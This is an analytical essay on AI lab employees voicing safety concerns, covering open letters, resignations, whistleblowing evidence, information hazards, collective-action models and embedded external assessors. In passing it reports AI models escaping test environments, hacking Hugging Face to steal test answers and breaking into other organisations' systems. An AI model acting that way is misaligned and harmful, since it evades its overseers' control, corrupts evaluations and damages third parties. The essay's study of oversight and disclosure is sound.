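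The other common complaint was that the signatories hadn't revealed much. In the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific allegation by Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The *Times* later reported that Microsoft had changed its account and acknowledged that a test in India had used an early version of the model before a joint safety board reviewed it. Nobody could settle the letter's general claims about recklessness this way.

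Several of the reforms associated with the letter came before it. OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline in March 2024 and dropped its non-disparagement terms in May. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign probably helped bring about the second change. The letter may well have influenced Anthropic's later concession on its severance agreements, in July, and the commitments on raising concerns that both companies published in October. No leading company appears to have accepted the fourth principle, or to have built a process that sends concerns to regulators and independent experts as well as the board.

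SB 53 and Senator Grassley's bill both protect some reports of dangers that break no law, which the signatories had complained were unprotected. But California legislators had already included whistleblower protections in an AI bill introduced in February 2024, which the governor later vetoed. The letter probably strengthened the case for an existing idea.

Leaving also freed Kokotajlo to publish. In 2025 he and several colleagues released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies lose control of AI. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

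### A statement that chief executives could sign

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of several rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

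They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These might include a way to verify that a rival has slowed down. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

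SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the software developer Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. Of the original signatories, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement by the second day, so most signatories risked very little, although the earliest may not have known how their employers would react.

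Achiam signed it, as did Nanda, Hubinger and Coxon. Achiam's signature is consistent with his objection in 2024, because the statement revealed no confidences.

The list is less representative than its length suggests. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quoted a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. He thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate. People who didn't sign may have disagreed or may not have seen the statement in time.

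Soares complained that the signatories were still "softpedaling". They had opened by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He compared them to engineers who can't agree whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and who begin by praising what it could do for commuters. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording but thought the vagueness was necessary to get so many signatures. That seems right, and the vagueness limits what anyone can infer from the list. The signatories agree that the world should prepare to slow down, but someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

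Politicians and executives responded quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had talked about the "need" to slow down. Within a week, Gottheimer became one of the members of Congress to back the statement (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that the world would handle AI sensibly, mainly because of the news.

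Nobody can separate the effect of the statement from that of the hacking that preceded it. Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, mentioned the models' escapes before he mentioned the signatories. In September the sponsors of the strongest state AI laws called such incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to the employees' statement. But both companies had announced pauses to some of their testing when they disclosed the incidents, so they might have paused training anyway.

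The signatories had addressed their request to the federal government, which was less receptive. Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that by mid-September President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown and attacking Anthropic.

### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he posted on X that he had resigned and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He was leaving the industry and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

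He didn't accuse either company of breaking a law or hiding an accident. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the race to force companies to skip steps in overseeing their models.

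Support from Hubinger and Marks made this harder to dismiss as one young man's opinion. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Marks, who stressed he was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Hubinger later explained that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future ones that could repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Some of the alarmed coverage missed that distinction.

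Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's post prompted him to publish *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that week (Benton, 2026). He said many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building, and argued that a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever knowing. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' models.

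Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, while Hubinger and Marks, as far as anyone outside can tell, paid no price.

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had responded by calling the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg reported. Senator Bernie Sanders told reporters he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

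Coxon can't have inspired that bill, because the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey about it the day after he resigned. The proposal must have been drafted before then, and the pollsters had probably done most or all of their interviews too. Common Dreams reported that 68% of the more than 1,300 likely voters surveyed supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. Those figures suggest that Coxon was addressing people who already largely agreed with him, though he may still have won the bill more attention.

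Opinion had been turning against AI for months. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told the Quinnipiac poll in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A post like Coxon's seems more likely to raise the 6% figure than the 27% figure, by making people think about a danger they already half believed in.

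To measure the effect of Coxon's post, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September, and none appears to have done so. Morning Consult repeated its questions for Anthropic in August and September, but they were about what AI would be able to do. Even a well-timed poll would have trouble separating the post's effect from that of other events. OpenAI's leaders had published their own warnings the weekend before. On 9 September, Anthropic released an assessment, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Several chief executives then called for a slowdown, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits those calls with increasing public attention further.

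### A similar warning that changed little

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned seven months earlier with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the company. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he also said the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

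Lichtenberg counted about a million views of Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours, and The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* put the eventual total above 7 million. That is a large audience for a resignation letter, but less than a twentieth of the 159 million views that Coxon's post received within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). No law or company policy seems to have resulted from Sharma's letter.

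Sharma had worked at Anthropic for two and a half years and knew it better than Coxon, who had been there four months, but Sharma's letter was vaguer. He wrote about several global crises at once and gave no estimate of the danger from AI. Coxon said that AI's own builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and within a day a named colleague had given a numerical estimate of that risk.

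But clarity doesn't explain everything. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, left OpenAI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He was more senior than Coxon and criticised one company pointedly, yet his post drew only 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered. Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving, and by September 64% thought building them rapidly was a bad idea. An audience that resented the industry over electricity bills was more willing to hear that its products were dangerous.

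Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start because an influential account happens to share a post early. It can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

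Leike and Sharma were still prominent enough for journalists to report their resignations. Other insiders have presumably posted warnings that hardly anyone read, and nobody has counted them. An employee who expects an audience like Coxon's because she has seen Coxon's post is judging her chances from a warning that got attention and overlooking those that didn't.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

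Researchers have studied far more whistleblowers in finance than in AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Many of those employees suffered for it. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. That figure rests on few people, since 17% of 216 is about 37, and it covers only those who exposed some of the biggest scandals of the period.

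Surveys of ordinary workplaces give widely varying rates of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research organisation, found that 22% of American employees who reported misconduct in 2013 said they experienced retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in seven years, so some of the rise probably reflects changes in how the survey defined it or what employees counted as retaliation. These surveys also mostly cover reports to managers, so they offer little guidance to someone considering going to the press.

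Money affects who comes forward. The US government pays people who expose fraud against it a share of what it recovers. These rewards can be large in healthcare because public programmes pay so many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more safety complaints with the federal regulator when their state raised unemployment benefits, which suggests that people speak up more readily when losing a job would hurt them less.

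By that reasoning, AI researchers with millions of dollars in the bank should be unusually willing to talk, but unvested shares discourage them. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that those granting more were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. An AI company that grants shares for innocent reasons may still end up with staff who are less willing to speak out.

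*Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that a company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around a whistleblowing allegation, and by 7.3% when the allegation involved manipulated earnings. The prospect of exposure may also deter fraud. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimated that the SEC's reward programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the companies it newly affected.

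Much of this may not apply to warnings about lawful activity. A fraud has already happened and has usually left documents, so a regulator can establish whether the whistleblower is right, punish the company and pay her a reward. When Coxon said that the industry was gambling with people's lives, he gave regulators no violation to investigate and no fine from which to reward him. The threat of exposure can also deter companies from fraud, but it can't work the same way on a company that has already described the danger of extinction in its own prospectus.

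AI staff who state only a belief may also face less danger than the 82% figure suggests. Someone who exposes a fraud accuses her bosses of a crime, whereas Hubinger's bosses publicly share his fear. AI researchers can also find other work easily. Someone who reveals confidential test results is in a position more like that of the people in the fraud study, and could be sued as well.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, is a closer comparison. In 2021 she gave the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal* tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Much of the conduct she described was legal. Within weeks the company paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and she testified before the Senate. But years of hearings on children's safety produced no comprehensive federal law. Her experience suggests that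 AI insiders who go public are more likely to get attention than legislation, especially since her documents were far better evidence than anything in the AI warnings.

### Is it marketing?

Sceptics suspect that warnings like Hubinger's advertise the product to investors, and say a frightened government might write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Axios reported both charges in September. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture their regulators. He also understands why the public dismissed their warnings for so long.

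The charge about regulation fits "Pacing the Frontier" better than it fits the individual warnings. A leading company might welcome an agreement that slows everyone down, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Executives who stood to gain in this way signed the statement, and their companies endorsed it. But 62 people at Meta, which has been trying to catch up, also signed, as did staff at start-ups such as Thinking Machines. A coordinated slowdown would probably hurt these companies commercially.

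Anthropic's share sale is a crude test of the charge about investors. On 19 November the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A day earlier, a group that grew to more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, had condemned the risks Anthropic was taking. Ten weeks of warnings evidently didn't deter investors. But the warnings don't seem to have raised the valuation either, since Nolan had reported just after Coxon resigned that it could approach $2 trillion. Neither figure can settle the matter, because so much else affects share prices.

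The marketing theory also has to explain people who gave up money. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an alarmed employee is promoting the company and a 70% chance that he is sincere. Suppose also that one promoter in 50 would resign before his shares vested, compared with one sincere person in five. After he resigns, the chance that he was promoting the company is

(0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

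The inputs are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as promoters rarely give up what they are trying to increase in value.

A sincere insider can still be wrong, however. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the industry, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may have been completely honest, but a listener who has ruled out marketing as a motive still has to ask whether the speaker knows enough to be right.

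### What would make a warning credible

Giving up equity is evidence that a speaker means what he says. A checkable fact is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on his honesty. A statement that makes the speaker or his employer look bad, called a statement against interest, falls in between. People seldom invent embarrassing things about themselves, but they can be mistaken about them. The table applies these standards to the episodes above.

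| Warning | Equity given up | Checkable facts | Against interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and the 2024 letter | He risked most of his family's wealth but seems to have kept it | One, about Microsoft's test | Yes, for those with OpenAI shares |
| Pacing the Frontier | None | None new | Partly, since a slowdown could also hold back rivals |
| Coxon | His unvested Anthropic shares, but he kept his OpenAI shares | None new | Yes |
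| Hubinger and Marks | None | Marks cited hacks that companies had disclosed | Yes, since they said alignment was unsolved |
| Sharma | Probably only unvested shares | None | Yes, since he criticised his team's working conditions and himself |

Coxon's remaining shares, which are in OpenAI, slightly weaken his claim to be disinterested. He told Axios, correctly, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but OpenAI was preparing its own listing. Still, if he had been trying to promote OpenAI, he probably wouldn't have said that its staff understood the danger less well than Anthropic's.

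Hubinger gave up nothing, but his warning is still one of the more credible ones because he was reporting that his own team had not solved the problem it works on. His statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is also firmer than his 10% figure, since the company could refute it by publishing one.

The people who signed in 2024 were in a harder position than the table suggests, because they had agreed not to reveal the facts that would have made them more convincing. Critics then complained that they had revealed so few facts. Anonymous sources, such as those who spoke to Axios in November 2026, can say more about what happens inside a company, but readers can't see what those sources stand to lose.

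Marks partly got around the problem by supporting his forecast with facts that AI companies had already published. He pointed out that models from more than one developer had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real businesses. Any reader could look up those incidents, and he revealed no secrets by mentioning them, but they don't show that AI will kill everyone.

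## Can speaking out do harm, and can insiders decide together?

A true warning can make a danger worse. An engineer might prove that a model is dangerous by publishing the method her company used to train it, and so help a more careless company build one. The worst harms of this kind come from revealing facts. Sharing a belief is much safer, though it can still speed up the race between AI companies or leave the public tired of warnings.

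### When the truth is dangerous

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type, a data hazard, comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. At an AI company, comparable details include a model's weights and the exact wording that gets past its safeguards.

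Revealing a general approach can be an idea hazard even without details, because a capable reader can work them out. Sometimes a reader only needs to know that something can be done. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published little about how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but after OpenAI's announcement it knew the idea could succeed. An insider who reveals that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability likewise tells rivals that the ability is achievable.

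Bostrom also counted a firm's loss of intellectual property to a competitor as a hazard, but it is the firm that is harmed. The loss endangers the public only if the competitor is less careful or the whole industry moves faster as a result. Companies have an obvious reason to blur that distinction, so an insider shouldn't assume that every secret her employer guards would be dangerous if others learned it.

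Security weaknesses are easier to judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner's public complaint that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" can't have helped a foreign spy much, but a list of unprotected servers would have. An insider can tell the public that the problem exists and give such a list only to people who can fix it.

Drawing attention to facts that are already public can still do damage. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. For example, a terrorist may have thousands of possible weapons to choose from, and experts who publicly agree on the most worrying one shorten the search. Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

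### What a belief can do

A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone also implies that it may soon be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to have it first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but Szilard couldn't have known that at the time.

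Bostrom explained why even the leader in such a race may be worse off if it speeds up its research. If a country's discoveries leak, and leak faster the further ahead it gets, extra research may not widen its lead and may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

This was a stronger reason for silence ten years ago than it is now. Governments and investors already believe that AI will be powerful, so a warning from one more researcher is unlikely to make them want it much more. But a claim about timing could still matter if it came from someone in a position to know. A rival might cut its testing short if it heard an insider say, "We are three months from automating our own research."

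Bostrom's account covers only true information, but false alarms can also do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, presumably because people had learned to ignore warnings.

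AI warnings are especially exposed to this because a correct warning can look false. If the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity will survive the decade, and many people will then remember the forecast as a mistake. An insider can limit the damage by giving a probability rather than a flat prediction, and by naming events that would make her more or less worried before then.

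Warnings can also change how a company treats the people who give them. Bostrom's "knowing-too-much hazard" is the risk that having certain information makes a person a target or an object of dislike, and his "signaling hazard" is the risk from what a statement reveals about the speaker. Neel Nanda's fear that executives would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" combines the two. If managers stop inviting worried staff to meetings about test results, those left in the room will be the least likely to object. Stating a belief can cause this because it shows managers who is worried. Leaking a fact can do more harm, since the company may respond by restricting everyone's access.

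Disclosure could also give AI developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, acknowledged this.

### One mistake among ten people

Suppose ten insiders all have a document showing how a model learned to design pathogens. All of them want what is best for the world, and publishing the document would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging this, independently of the others, and anyone who misjudges it will publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance that somebody publishes is

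1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

With twenty people it would be 88%. Nobody in the example is reckless, and each person is right nine times out of ten.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, and each follows her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic person effectively decides. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, began with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

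The 65% depends heavily on the insiders making mistakes independently. Ten colleagues who learned to think about risk from the same essays may all be right or wrong together. In that case the figure could be as low as 10%, but the colleagues would be unable to catch one another's errors.

If their errors are independent, even a little consultation helps a lot. There is a 26% chance that at least two of the ten make the mistake, and a 7% chance that at least three do. Requiring three people to agree before anyone publishes would therefore prevent most of the harmful disclosures. It would block almost none of the good ones, because when publishing is right, at least three of the ten will nearly always see it. Requiring all ten to agree would be a bad rule, because a single mistaken objector could suppress a necessary warning, and there would be at least one 65% of the time.

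Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. People can follow it by sharing their reasons, by lowering their confidence because others have held back, or by deferring to the group or an institution.

Physicists had tried something similar in 1939. Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments on whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and in April it published a result suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, the German chemist Paul Harteck told his country's military about the prospect of nuclear explosives. In 1940 American physicists began to hold back uranium papers in a more organised way, and Fermi kept quiet about his finding that pure graphite worked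 well in a reactor. German scientists, misled by a poor measurement, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference that made.

There are good objections to the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies by defending people who act without society's consent, and it quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Many people who exposed frauds or championed unpopular truths would have stayed silent if they had needed their colleagues' approval. But most of them were revealing wrongdoing, and a mistaken accusation can be corrected, while a recipe for a pathogen can't be taken back once it is published. The principle therefore deserves much more weight for dangerous information of that kind than for an opinion or an account of misconduct.

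A different reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, shows that the problem shrinks when people allow for their own fallibility. An insider who wants to publish should ask why nine others with the same document haven't. If they all considered it and decided against it, she is probably wrong. If they are afraid, or each assumes that somebody else will do it, she can't infer from their silence whether publishing is wise.

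### Everyone waits for someone else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which the group needs only one volunteer and everybody would prefer it to be someone else. Suppose *N* employees know about a dangerous incident. A single report to the authorities would be worth *b* to each of them, but anyone who reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody reports, nobody gets anything.

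Let *q* be the chance that any one employee stays silent. An employee who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain. If she stays silent, she gets *b* as long as at least one of the other *N* − 1 speaks. The chance that all the others stay silent is *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, so an employee who stays silent gets *b*(1 − *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>) on average.

If speaking were worth more, everybody would speak, and then each would do better by leaving it to the rest. If silence were worth more, nobody would speak, and then each would do better by speaking. When everyone behaves alike, the only stable outcome is therefore the one in which the two are worth the same:

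*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(*N*−1)</sup>.

The chance that all *N* stay silent is *q*<sup>*N*</sup>, or (*c*/*b*)<sup>*N*/(*N*−1)</sup>. The table gives the results when anyone who speaks loses a fifth as much as each person gains from the report.

| Employees who know | Chance that each speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
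| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

An employee on her own would always speak up, because the benefit exceeds the cost. Adding witnesses makes silence more likely. It doesn't make the employees better off either, since each still gets *b* − *c* on average, which she could have had by speaking up. The group would do best by agreeing on who will report, but each member wants it to be someone else.

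The benefit, *b*, must account for the chance that the report works. Suppose an employee values her life at $10 million and thinks a report would cut her own risk of dying by one percentage point. The report is worth $100,000 to her. If making it would cost her $1 million in unvested shares, *c* is larger than *b*, and self-interest would keep her quiet even if she were the only person who knew. She will speak only if she also cares about other people's lives, and if she counts even a few thousand of them, the cost is tiny compared with the benefit. On this model, if many people who care about others stayed silent, it would mean they doubt a report would achieve anything.

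Experiments support part of the model. In a 1968 study by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talked over an intercom from separate rooms, and each then heard a recorded seizure that seemed to come from another student. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

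So each person became much less likely to act, as Diekmann's formula predicts. But if real groups had behaved at those rates, the chance that nobody helped would have been 15% with one listener, 0.38<sup>2</sup> or 14% with two, and 0.69<sup>5</sup> or 16% with five. The extra listeners offset each person's greater reluctance, whereas the formula predicts that the chance of nobody helping should rise. The 17% in the table is best read as an illustration of the problem, not a forecast for a real company.

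### The smoke-filled room

Another 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley suggests a different reason for silence. They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire while they waited. Smoke then began to come through a vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, by which time it was hard to see through.

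Eighteen of the 24 students who waited alone (75%) left to report the smoke. Another ten students each waited with two men secretly working for the researchers. These men glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The others coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their forms.

In the remaining eight sessions, three ordinary students waited together. If each had behaved as students did when alone, there would have been a 98% chance (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>) that at least one of them reported the smoke. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38%.

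Students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Each had seen the others' calm faces and concluded that there was nothing to worry about, while the others did the same. Reporting the smoke took only a walk down the corridor, and they do not seem to have been waiting for someone else to do it.

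There were few groups and the students were strangers, so the exact percentages don't carry over to an AI company, but the mechanism might. A researcher who sees an alarming test result and then watches her colleagues calmly prepare the release could easily decide that she has misunderstood it, and her calm would then reassure them.

### Which problem do insiders have?

The unilateralist's curse applies when insiders disagree about whether a disclosure would help, any one of them can make it, and nobody can undo it. The clearest example is publishing a training method to prove that it is dangerous. The volunteer's dilemma applies when insiders agree that a report would help, one report is enough, and the person who makes it suffers the consequences alone. Ten people who know that their company has hidden a serious incident from the state of California face this dilemma.

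Public warnings about extinction fit neither model well. They reveal no secrets, so one mistaken speaker does limited harm. One warning is also not usually enough, since a forecast from fifty researchers is more convincing than the same forecast from one. The smoke-filled room is probably the better comparison for opinions, because staff may not know how many of their colleagues agree with them.

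An insider who sees no one speaking out can't tell which of these situations she is in, but she can often find out by asking a few people.

### Statements, surveys and sealed reports

A joint statement reduces the risk to each signatory, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once. It also checks individual judgement, since everyone who signs has to think the statement is wise. "Pacing the Frontier" had both advantages, with the trade-off that its wording was vague.

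After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter within days threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He was back within a week. This is the fastest example of collective pressure at an AI company, and it shows that AI researchers can organise quickly, though they weren't trying to slow development. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, and a planned sale of employees' shares was at stake, so for many the letter protected their money. Threatening to leave unless the company delayed a model would put that money at risk.

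The first few signatures are the hardest to get. An organiser can help by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only if, say, 100 people sign, so that nobody ends up as one of only three public signatories. Asking for a spokesperson works less well. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) considers a group that takes offers anonymously and then picks one volunteer to do the job. The chance that nobody offers still rises with the size of the group. With the same stakes as before, it is about 1% for two people and 6% for ten, compared with the earlier 4% and 17%.

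Anonymous surveys go further because nobody has to volunteer. They would also have helped in the smoke-filled room experiment, where each student needed to know what the others privately thought. Anthropic has shown it can poll its staff within days, though it wasn't asking about catastrophe.

A survey can estimate how many people know a damaging fact without revealing who they are. Suppose a pollster asks, "Have you seen a test result that the company should have reported and didn't?" Each employee secretly flips a coin. She answers yes if it lands heads, whatever the truth, and answers honestly if it lands tails. A yes doesn't reveal what she has seen, since it may only mean the coin landed heads. But if 60% of a large workforce say yes, about 50 points of that come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20%. The coin makes the estimate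 less precise, so the method suits a company of thousands better than a team of twelve.

A trusted intermediary can help an insider assess the facts. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets an insider ask outside experts a question anonymously, without handing over confidential documents. She gets a second judgement, but from someone who hasn't seen her evidence.

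A bolder design would follow the model of Callisto, an American nonprofit that helps survivors of sexual assault. A survivor can record the attacker's identity in encrypted form, and Callisto connects her with help only when another person names the same attacker. An intermediary for AI staff could hold sealed reports and open them once three employees had described the same incident. No employee would have to go first, and the service would apply the three-person rule that cuts mistaken disclosures from 65% to 7%. Nobody appears to run such a service for AI companies. It would fail if only one person knew about the danger or if the danger couldn't wait for a third report, and the sealed files would attract hackers.

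### Outside assessors in the building

In autumn 2026 the two largest AI start-ups began letting independent assessors work inside their offices. In principle, this helps with both failures. Reporting is the assessors' job, so no employee has to volunteer to speak out. The assessors also see the evidence and decide together what to publish, with the company checking for dangerous details, so publication doesn't depend on the boldest person's judgement.

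Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained in October that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the material to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, though those examiners are somewhat more independent because a bank can't dismiss them.

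METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy to prevent leaks. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR again, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and the research organisations Apollo Research and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements whose publication terms are clearest.

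| Assessor | Scope | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can disclose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with near-employee access | Information in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Its main conclusions, and whether they rest on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the limits and redactions affected its conclusions |
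| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models | Intellectual property, other nonpublic information and all results on internal-only models | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

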